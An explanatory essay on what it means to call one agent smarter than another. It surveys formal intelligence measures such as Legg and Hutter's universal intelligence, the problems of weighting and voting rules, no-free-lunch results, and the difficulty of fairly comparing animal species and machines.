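# What it means for one agent to be smarter than another, and how intelligence gaps are defined and measured

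## What is claimed when one agent is called smarter than another

Teachers say that one pupil is smarter than another, zoologists make similar claims about crows and monkeys, and software companies make them about their latest models. Psychologists have tested human intelligence in roughly the modern way since 1905, when Alfred Binet gave French children thirty short tasks and compared each child's result with those of others the same age. Attempts to measure animals and machines by the same standard as people are newer, and they start without an agreed definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists all defined intelligence somewhat differently.

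How intelligence is defined can have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI under which some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI reaches "artificial general intelligence". Since October 2025 the contract has required a panel of experts to verify any announcement that OpenAI has done so. The panel will have to decide what the term means before it can verify the announcement.

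### Agents, environments and scores

Much of the formal work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a crow, a chess program or a company. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets observations and scores from. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), say an environment can be a whole world or a game of tic-tac-toe. A single task or game counts as one environment, and a domain is a family of related tasks, such as chess, bargaining or mathematics.

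An agent's score is a number that measures how well it did. Legg and Hutter calculate it from rewards, because rewards can convey a goal to an agent that doesn't understand language, as when a trainer teaches a dog with treats.

Even in a fixed environment, the score depends on when the tester stops counting. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent picks 0 or 1 each round and earns that many points. One agent picks at random. A second agent picks 0 for the first 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, then picks at random. After 100 rounds, the random agent has about 50 points and the second agent has none. They are level by round 200, and by round 5,000 the second agent leads by 4,900 points to about 2,500.

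Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the best-known informal definition: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They based it on what ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, had in common, which was an individual dealing with an environment, some kind of goal, and an ability to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They then turned it into a formula that gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

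The "wide range" is necessary. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that no single environment can serve as a measure of intelligence, at least where chance plays no part. However clever an agent is, a second agent that ignores its surroundings and replays a list of the first agent's moves in that environment will earn exactly the same total reward.

The word "ability" matters too, because a less intelligent agent can sometimes succeed where a more intelligent one fails. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger points at one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in that round the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. The definition therefore has to measure whether an agent's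 choices could be expected to work, given what it knew.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He separates this skill from the quality of an agent's goals, so a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on a beach could be extremely intelligent. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a person who plans carefully for every future day except Tuesdays, about which the person does not care at all. Philosophers may call this indifference irrational, but Bostrom argues that such a person could still be extremely intelligent.

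These two definitions are close, but Bostrom defines intelligence by an agent's faculties, while Legg and Hutter define it by what the agent achieves. Legg and Hutter don't name faculties because they see intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including some that humans may lack, and consider its internal workings irrelevant if it performs. The two definitions can give different results for a person who loses the use of both hands, since that person can achieve fewer goals but plan as well as before. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom himself of using three definitions in his later book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity along a single dimension, and the means-ends skill just described.

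### Five things that pass for intelligence

Knowledge is the easiest to separate from intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent because it holds a great deal of knowledge, and they answer that knowledge counts only when an agent can use it.

Trained skill is harder to tell apart from intelligence because the two look alike from outside. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge table of video-game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and plays that move. With enough entries it plays the game superbly, but it has learned almost nothing that would help with another game. Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill with training data or by building in the answers.

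A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any mathematician, but hardly anyone thinks it is smarter. Legg and Hutter do, however, count speed of learning toward intelligence, since an agent with unlimited time could solve many hard problems by trying everything.

People disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should account for the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat had human-level abilities in learning and problem-solving, we would not think it more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), where he calculates an agent's intelligence by dividing its power to steer outcomes by the resources it used, or by the amount of design work that went into it. Both total ability and ability relative to resources are worth knowing, but anyone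 who reports that one program is smarter than another should say which they mean, especially if the smarter one had a thousand times the computing power.

Power is the hardest case for the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls offering roughly Legg and Hutter's definition in conversation and running into the awkward consequence that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that rulers get their power from authority and from the trust of people who cooperate with them, much more than from outthinking everybody. Legg and Hutter's version can avoid the conclusion about Stalin because it compares agents that face the same environments, so a fair tester would have to take away his army and secret police or give them to both sides. Everyday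 talk about "achieving goals" tends to leave that condition out.

### Four readings of the claim

Someone who says "A is smarter than B" may mean any of four things.

The most demanding claim is dominance, which means that A does at least as well as B on every task and better on at least one. Dominance can be claimed without deciding how much chess matters compared with cookery, but it is rarely true. If the list of tasks includes everything conceivable, it is almost never true, since wherever A and B would act differently, somebody can invent a task that rewards B's choice. A claim of dominance therefore only makes sense over a stated list of tasks.

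More often people mean that A has a higher average score than B over many tasks, with someone choosing how much each task counts. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is close to an average weighted by wages. Legg and Hutter's formula is also a weighted average. They think that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low value on it. Deep Blue would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, because the crude program can learn simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

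Calling A smarter than B can also mean that A needs less experience than B to get good at new tasks. This idea is central to Chollet's own definition, and it can reverse the usual judgment of who is smarter. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult knows more and makes fewer mistakes, but the child may adapt faster. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while definitions based on learning may be so tight that they measure a knack for one kind of puzzle.

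Calling A smarter than B can also mean that A beats B when they compete. Chess players compare themselves this way, and rating systems such as Elo turn many such results into numbers. A win is hard to dispute, but it is evidence about the game that was played, under the rules that were used.

Whether a strong chess engine is smarter than a ten-year-old who knows how the pieces move depends on which of the four claims is meant. Neither dominates, because the engine is better at chess and the child is better at reading a story, packing a bag or guessing why a friend is upset. On an average across tasks, the child does better unless chess has a large weight. Suppose, with invented marks out of 100, that the engine gets 100 for chess and 0 for nine other tasks, while the child gets 10 for chess and 60 for each of the others. With equal weights the child averages 55 and the engine 10, and the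 engine leads only when chess carries more than 40 percent of the total weight. If both are taught a new card game, the child plays passably by the end of an afternoon, while the engine can't start because it has no way to take in the rules. If they play each other at chess, the engine wins every game.

Chollet convincingly explains why chess feels like such good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human master must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. Chess skill in a person is therefore a sign of general ability. We can't infer the same about an engine, because it can reach that skill by a shortcut that doesn't require general ability.

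Some observers find this too convenient. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter holds that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanism as soon as a machine acquires it. Chollet replies that these critics confuse a process with its product, because the intelligence behind a chess program belonged to the people who wrote it. That seems right for a hand-written engine, but it is less decisive for a program that learns. Chollet allows that such a program may be intelligent, though a good score alone won't show it. The reply also commits Chollet to the strong conclusion that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself is to acquire a broad range of skills.

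### Who is ahead, by how much, and what the lead allows

Settling on what "smarter" means still leaves open which agent is ahead, how large its lead is, and what that lead lets it do. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Two agents can be compared without giving either one a score. Alexander treats environments as voters in an election, where each votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections with three or more options, shows that with finitely many voters, any rule that meets two modest fairness conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here a dictator would be a single environment that settles every comparison, which the replay argument rules out. With infinitely many environments, some rules meet the conditions without a dictator, and Alexander shows that they order agents consistently. Mathematicians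 can prove that such rules exist but cannot write one down, so the order cannot be used to compare two real agents.

What we can say about the size of a lead depends on the kind of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Temperature illustrates the three kinds that matter here. A cook who lines up three bowls of water by touch, from coldest to hottest, has an ordinal scale. It gives only their order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 and the labels 1, 7, 400 are equally good. Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two readings are 68 and 50. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, with equal steps and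 a true zero. The two readings are about 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer water is about 3.5 percent hotter.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. Without a defined zero, it is meaningless to say that one person is "twice as smart" as another on an IQ test. A modern IQ score shows where a person falls within a group, on a bell curve centred on 100. Legg and Hutter thought this approach would not work for machines, because machines' performance might differ by many orders of magnitude and the reference group would change with every advance in technology.

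The kind of scale also limits which reading of "smarter" a tester can use. Dominance requires only a ranking on each task, and a contest requires only a winner, but an average also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Suppose A scores 9 and 1 on two tasks, and B scores 6 and 5. B has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. Squaring all the scores preserves the ranking on each task but puts A ahead, 41 to 30.5. If the original scores were only ordinal, the data give no reason to prefer either result. This is part of why *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) can object that no one can clearly explain how wide the gap between AI and humans is, despite all the available scores.

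Measuring how much smarter one agent is than another is not enough to know what the smarter agent can do with that advantage. The effect depends on where the thresholds are, just as five degrees of warming melts ice that starts at minus two but does nothing visible to water at ten. In human affairs, those thresholds often depend on things other than intelligence. Patel points to Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while the country that had many people like him built an empire. One reader replied to the essay by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. On that view, intelligence may contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

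## Choosing the tasks and how much each one counts

If A dominates B on a list of tasks, no choice of weights can put B ahead. But dominance gives only a partial order, which leaves many pairs of agents unranked because each wins at least one task. If ten tasks were decided by independent coin tosses, one agent would win all ten in only 2 of the 1,024 possible outcomes. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common than that, but every task added to the list gives the weaker agent another chance to win one.

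No agent dominates any other on a list of every task that a computer could run. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For two agents A and B, they construct a task that copies another task up to a point where A and B act differently, then gives full reward forever for B's choice and none for any other. The argument works even if B never does anything.

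Anyone who wants to rank every pair of agents therefore has to weigh wins on some tasks against losses on others. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, accepts that true intelligence probably doesn't place all agents in a single order, but points out that psychologists study IQ scores anyway.

### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's formula makes the trade with a weighted sum:

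Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing "one" wins half the time, and guessing "none" or "two" each wins a quarter of the time.

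V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent earns in that environment, averaged over chance. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Researchers more often discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round. But an agent that discounts by 5 percent a round has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever the percentage, some tasks require planning further ahead than the agent has reason to.

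E is the set of all environments that meet this limit and whose probabilities a program can calculate. It includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss. Legg and Hutter leave out all other environments because no computer could run a test that included them, and most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

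Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average only if simple patterns are common in the test.

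A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a world with a rich and unpredictable structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Their formula gives this world a low weight because describing it takes a long program, regardless of how easy it is.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, while agent B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Which agent scores higher overall depends on how much weight each environment gets.

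| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total if K is 1 and 2 | Total if K is 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

If K is 1 for the first environment and 2 for the second, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and A's total is 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525. If the two K values are swapped, B leads, although neither agent has changed. A leads only when the first environment carries more than four sevenths (about 57 percent) of the combined weight.

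Legg and Hutter can rank some simple agents without computing their total scores. In one of their environments, a playground slide, an agent earns a small reward each round it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns a much larger reward. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance. An agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs, and because it can also do everything the first agent can, it generally scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. It weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a person would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. They even wonder whether some learning programs would score about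 as well as a person.

### The machine behind the weights

No program can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest description requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians still define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, even though they can only check for some patterns. For an actual test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) takes up one such measure, the Speed Prior, and notes that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments.

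The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and many different machines would qualify. Switching machines changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and in the example above a single bit was enough to change which agent scored higher.

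Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how far someone could exploit this. They could pick any environment and design a machine that runs it whenever the program is the single digit 1, with every other environment's program starting with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and with ten or more zeros, all the others together have less than a thousandth. The universal intelligence measure is then, in effect, a single-environment test again.

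Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine, which sets how much each environment counts, can make AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, look stupid. If a version of AIXI is built for one machine, a second machine can give 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment where that version's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, some machine gives it very nearly the highest score available. This includes an agent that does nothing, because the machine can give most of the weight to an environment that punishes doing anything else.

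An obvious remedy is to allow only "natural" machines, but nobody has managed to define which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rate machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another. The attempt failed because the ratings have no stable solution. Another proposal is to require a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but someone still has to choose that machine.

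Legg and Hutter had already warned that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the tester used only simple machines. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that very powerful agents will score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice would protect AIXI from Leike and Hutter's trap, which works only because the agent faces an irreversible choice with the wrong expectations. Neither point helps much in comparing two middling agents with similar scores, which is the comparison people usually want to make.

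Some critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents over a wide range of environments but sees no good reason to use Occam's razor. Hibbard argues that Occam's razor applies to answers, while the environments in an intelligence test are questions. A longer program poses a harder question, so arguably it should count for more. He concedes that the weight can't keep rising with complexity, because infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, so the most complex ones must count for almost nothing.

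### Why equal weights do not help

If every unequal weighting is open to dispute, a tester might limit the list to finitely many tasks and count them all equally. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem covers the case where the list contains every possible task of a given kind. The tasks are search problems, in which a method looks for a good result by trying one option after another without repeating any.

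A toy case with three closed boxes shows why the no-free-lunch theorem holds. Each box contains either a prize or nothing, so there are eight ways to fill them. A searcher who opens any two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight cases. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because when all eight cases count equally, the contents of one box give no information about the others. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) sets out a version of the theorem in which all search methods have the same probability of producing any given series of results, so no score based on those results can distinguish a clever method from a foolish one.

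Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act and collect rewards. His environments have a fixed number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. Each environment that gives a certain reward for an action has a twin that gives a different reward at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell from what it has seen which of the two it is in. If all the environments count equally, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. For example, when the only rewards are 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and one that acts at random both score 0.5.

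Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them because their weights are unequal. They are right, but Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that unequal weights alone don't favour any particular method. If one method beats another under some weightings, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. How well a method performs depends on how closely it fits the mix of problems it meets, so anyone who prefers one method has to argue for a particular mix. Wolpert says that attempts to refute the theorem with measures of complexity simply assume such a mix.

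Intelligence is still possible because the theorem holds only under demanding conditions. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all problems in a finite set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling any problem's values among its options always produces another problem in the set. They argue that problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, shuffling the heights among the squares of a map doesn't produce another landscape, because real hills have slopes. When searching for the highest point, a climber who keeps going uphill therefore has an advantage over one who wanders at random. A measure of intelligence has to rely on facts like the existence of slopes, drawn from the world in which the agents will act.

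### From random programs to realistic worlds

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The tester generates programs at random, runs each one as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get extra weight without the tester calculating K. The programs are in an adapted version of BF, a programming language that originally had eight commands. The tester discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond in a round. It also runs each environment with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

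Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs each. The simplest acted at random, and the next kept track of the average reward for each action. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Changing the number of symbols the programs could use on their tapes, or swapping the order of observations and rewards, had little effect on the results.

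This is encouraging evidence that an ordinary choice of machine can give sensible results, but all the variations were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness call it one data point. They expect a language built around lists, like Lisp, to give more weight to tasks involving lists, and one like Prolog to favour logical rules.

Legg and Veness describe a related test in which Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put people and a simple Q-learning program into small artificial worlds with random connections between their parts. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit such programs better than they suit people. If so, the result is weak evidence about which is smarter in the worlds people actually live in.

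José Hernández-Orallo, one of Insa-Cabrera's co-authors, had earlier set out with David Dowe to design a test for any kind of agent, biological or artificial (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010, *Measuring universal intelligence*). He and colleagues later objected that randomly generated environments almost never contain other agents, although humans and animals use much of their intelligence to deal with others. They proposed weights modelled on evolution, so that tasks would come from worlds full of competitors and partners that had survived selection. Those weights cannot be computed either, so they suggested building the test in stages, with agents that pass one level included in the tasks for the next.

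Hibbard's more modest remedy is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, set a minimum and maximum length, and use numbers for actions and observations. Similar actions would then usually have similar results, as they do in physics, so an agent could learn even though its experiences never exactly repeat.

These proposals answer the no-free-lunch objection by specifying which problems are likely. They also lose some of the universality that made the original formula attractive. A realistic set of tasks for a crow differs from one for a bond trader, and a score based on either set will favour the agent whose environment it reflects.

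### Letting the environments vote

In Alexander's election, each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there, so the method doesn't add rewards across environments. Multiplying an environment's rewards by 10,000 doesn't change the result, because only the order of the agents matters. In the two-environment example, A and B would get one vote each and tie.

His replay argument explains why the election needs many voters. In an environment without chance, the responses depend only on the agent's moves, so an agent that replays a fixed list of those moves earns the same reward as the agent that first made them. The proof excludes chance because if the environment shuffled a deck of cards before each game, the old moves might not suit the new cards.

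With several environments, the simplest rule is to let the majority decide, but that can lead to a cycle. Suppose that three agents finish in these orders on three tasks:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If agent A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3, then each agent loses to another by two tasks to one, and none is the smartest. Such cycles also occur in real matches between players. Weighting the tasks differently breaks the cycle only if one task has at least half the total weight. A task with more than half decides every comparison alone.

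Arrow's theorem shows that this is a general problem. It covers voting rules that produce a consistent ranking from any pattern of votes and meet two conditions. If every voter prefers one option to another, the result must agree, which here means that the rule respects dominance. The order of two options in the result must also depend only on how the voters rank those two. With finitely many voters and at least three options, the only such rules copy the ranking of one voter, the dictator. Alexander's three options are "A is smarter", "B is smarter" and "they are equal". He notes a possible loophole, because the theorem assumes that voters can rank the options freely in every election, while an environment's votes in different comparisons are linked. He doubts that anyone could exploit it much.

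The reason involves winning blocs, which are groups of voters that get their way whenever they agree. Whenever the voters split into two camps, one of them must be a winning bloc. To keep rankings consistent, the voters shared by any two winning blocs must also form a winning bloc. If one winning bloc puts A above B and another puts B above C, the result must put A above C, even if only the voters in both blocs do. Majority rule breaks this requirement. In the table, the blocs that put A above B and B above C share only task 1, and the other two tasks outvote it on A against C. If the smallest winning bloc in a finite election had two or more members, it could be split into two parts, and one of them would have to be a winning bloc. That would contradict its being the smallest, so it must be a single voter.

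Alexander's rules avoid a dictator because, with infinitely many voters, there need not be a smallest winning bloc. He takes the rules from a 1972 result by the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann. A serious drawback of these rules is that no finite bloc can win. If one did, splitting it repeatedly would lead back to a dictator. Results on any finite number of environments therefore make no difference to who is smarter, so A could beat B on the first billion tasks and still be ranked below B.

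Under Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score, as Hibbard observes. Alexander objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. His own rules avoid this bias, but only by ignoring the results of every test that anyone could complete.

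Choosing among the rules is also as arbitrary as choosing the reference machine. If the environments are numbered, and A wins in all the even ones and B in all the odd ones, then A is smarter under one rule without a dictator and B is smarter under another. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different rules might measure different kinds of intelligence. One rule might favour an agent that stops once it has earned enough, and another might favour an agent that carries on and risks heavy penalties.

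Alexander studies these rules because he can prove theorems about them, and some of the theorems are odd. Suppose that A and B form a team that acts as one or the other, depending on what it sees when their choices first differ. Under every rule of this kind, the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, even if the team always follows the member who will do better. Legg and Hutter's formula would give such a team a higher score than either member if each does better than the other somewhere, which is closer to what most people would expect.

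A tester with a finite list of tasks has to give up one of Arrow's conditions or go beyond rankings. Giving points for first, second and third place, as some sports leagues do, avoids cycles, but whether A finishes above B can then depend on how C did. Using the size of each score avoids that problem, but the tester must again choose weights and a scale. The tester can at least publish how far the weights could move before the order changed. In the two-environment example, the tester would report that A leads only if the first environment gets more than 57 percent of the weight.

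## Giving very different minds a fair test

Even when people agree on the tasks and how to weight them, two agents' scores can differ for reasons unrelated to intelligence. An animal may fail because it cannot grip the apparatus, or a language model because it wrote a sentence where the marking scheme allowed only one word. Psychologists who compare animal species have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they learned also applies to machines.

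### Bodies, practice and apparatus

Gibbons are small apes whose long, hooked hands suit them to swinging through trees. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells a well-known story in which gibbons seemed stupid because they could not use a stick to pull in a banana, until the researcher Benjamin Beck gave them tools that suited their hands. According to Cunningham's *Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)* (2006), the experiment Beck published in 1967 used strings instead. Beck tied banana to strings on a table outside the cage and raised the ends of the strings because gibbons have trouble picking a string up off a flat surface.

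In the easiest problem, a gibbon only had to pull the string, which took about nine seconds on average. In the hardest, the string ran from the cage, round a peg on the table and back toward the cage, with the food tied partway along. Pulling the loose end achieved nothing, so the gibbon had to pull the end tied to the cage, which moved the food further away before bringing it closer. All four gibbons solved this problem, in an average of 94 seconds, and Beck judged that they did at least as well as chimpanzees.

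Beck raised the strings in every problem and didn't test the same gibbons with flat strings, so his results can't show how much the raising helped. The gibbons also pulled strings that had no food attached, which makes it unclear what they understood. Beck thought the strings themselves interested them, but Cunningham suggests they may not have grasped that the string had to be tied to the food. In Cunningham's own experiments, gibbons raked in food well when the rake was already lined up with it, but badly when they had to position the rake themselves. They also showed little interest in handling the objects, so Cunningham was reluctant to blame a lack of intelligence for the poor results.

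In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) put fruit out of reach of three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and gave them bamboo sticks. The elephants used the sticks to scratch themselves and pry at the doors, but never to get the fruit. The researchers then hung fruit overhead and provided a large plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, to stand on, and a metal tub for the two adult females. In his seventh session, Kandula walked away from the fruit, came back a minute later, rolled the cube underneath it and climbed up with his front feet. He later fetched the cube from a place he couldn't see from the entrance, and when the cube was gone he used a tractor tyre.

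Foerder and colleagues think elephants don't reach for food with sticks because the trunk is also a nose. An elephant holding a stick curls back the tip of its trunk, so it can't smell or feel the food it is reaching for. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. It also doesn't explain why the two females never tried to move the tub to get the fruit in 28 sessions, even though both had learned to stand on it and to push large objects. Kandula's success refutes the claim that elephants can't solve such problems, but we can't infer much from it about how elephants in general compare with chimpanzees.

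Unequal practice can make a comparison as misleading as unsuitable equipment can. Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) reported that young chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults. Numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, university students and a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, both got about 80 percent right when the numerals stayed up for two-thirds of a second. When the numerals stayed up for only 210 milliseconds, the students' score fell to about 40 percent, while Ayumu's stayed near 80.

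Both species used the same apparatus and procedure, but Ayumu had had many practice sessions and the students had had none. Two people who later practised the task matched Ayumu's accuracy, and two university students who practised did substantially better. These tiny samples show that people can reach Ayumu's scores, but not how an average person and an average chimpanzee would compare after equal practice.

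Memory may not account for the whole score either. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of the difficulty was putting two-digit numbers in order.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a much larger comparison, of 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as finding hidden rewards and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans 59 percent. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about half as many. The researchers concluded that young children have special social skills rather than greater intelligence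 overall.

The chimpanzees' good scores on the physical tasks are some evidence against a general fault in how the researchers tested apes, since such a fault should have lowered those scores too. But the social tasks could still have been unfair, because a human always did the pointing, looking and demonstrating, so only the children were reading a member of their own species. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, the psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins say more broadly that every direct comparison in which humans outperformed apes had failed to match the two groups' testing environment and preparation.

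### Macphail's null hypothesis

Because of these difficulties, the psychologist Euan Macphail placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims that some non-human vertebrates are more intelligent than others. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) argued that experiments had failed to show any difference in intellect among these animals, so scientists should assume there is none. He called this the null hypothesis, a term from statistics for the assumption of no difference that researchers keep until evidence overturns it. He exempted humans, whose superior intellect he attributed to an inborn device for acquiring language.

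His argument depends on what psychologists call contextual variables, such as eyesight, hunger, liking for the reward and the ability to make the required movement. Testers can't make these equal across species, since it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is as hungry as a rat, but they can vary them. If one species fails whether slightly or very hungry, and another succeeds across the same range, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. This method, called systematic variation, takes so long that researchers had rarely used it.

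One of Macphail's examples shows how later experiments can undermine an apparent difference between species. Rats that ran down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward dropped to 16, and ended up slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming as fast as before. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and goldfish don't. But Bitterman later found that goldfish learn the kind of association that expectations require. Other researchers found that rats running for sugar water don't show the effect either when the solution becomes weaker, so by Bitterman's original reasoning, those rats would have no expectations.

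Macphail's colleagues were mostly hostile. Two of them called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", as Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. A more serious objection is that the hypothesis may be impossible to refute, because a defender can always suggest another contextual variable. Even *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to Macphail, concedes this.

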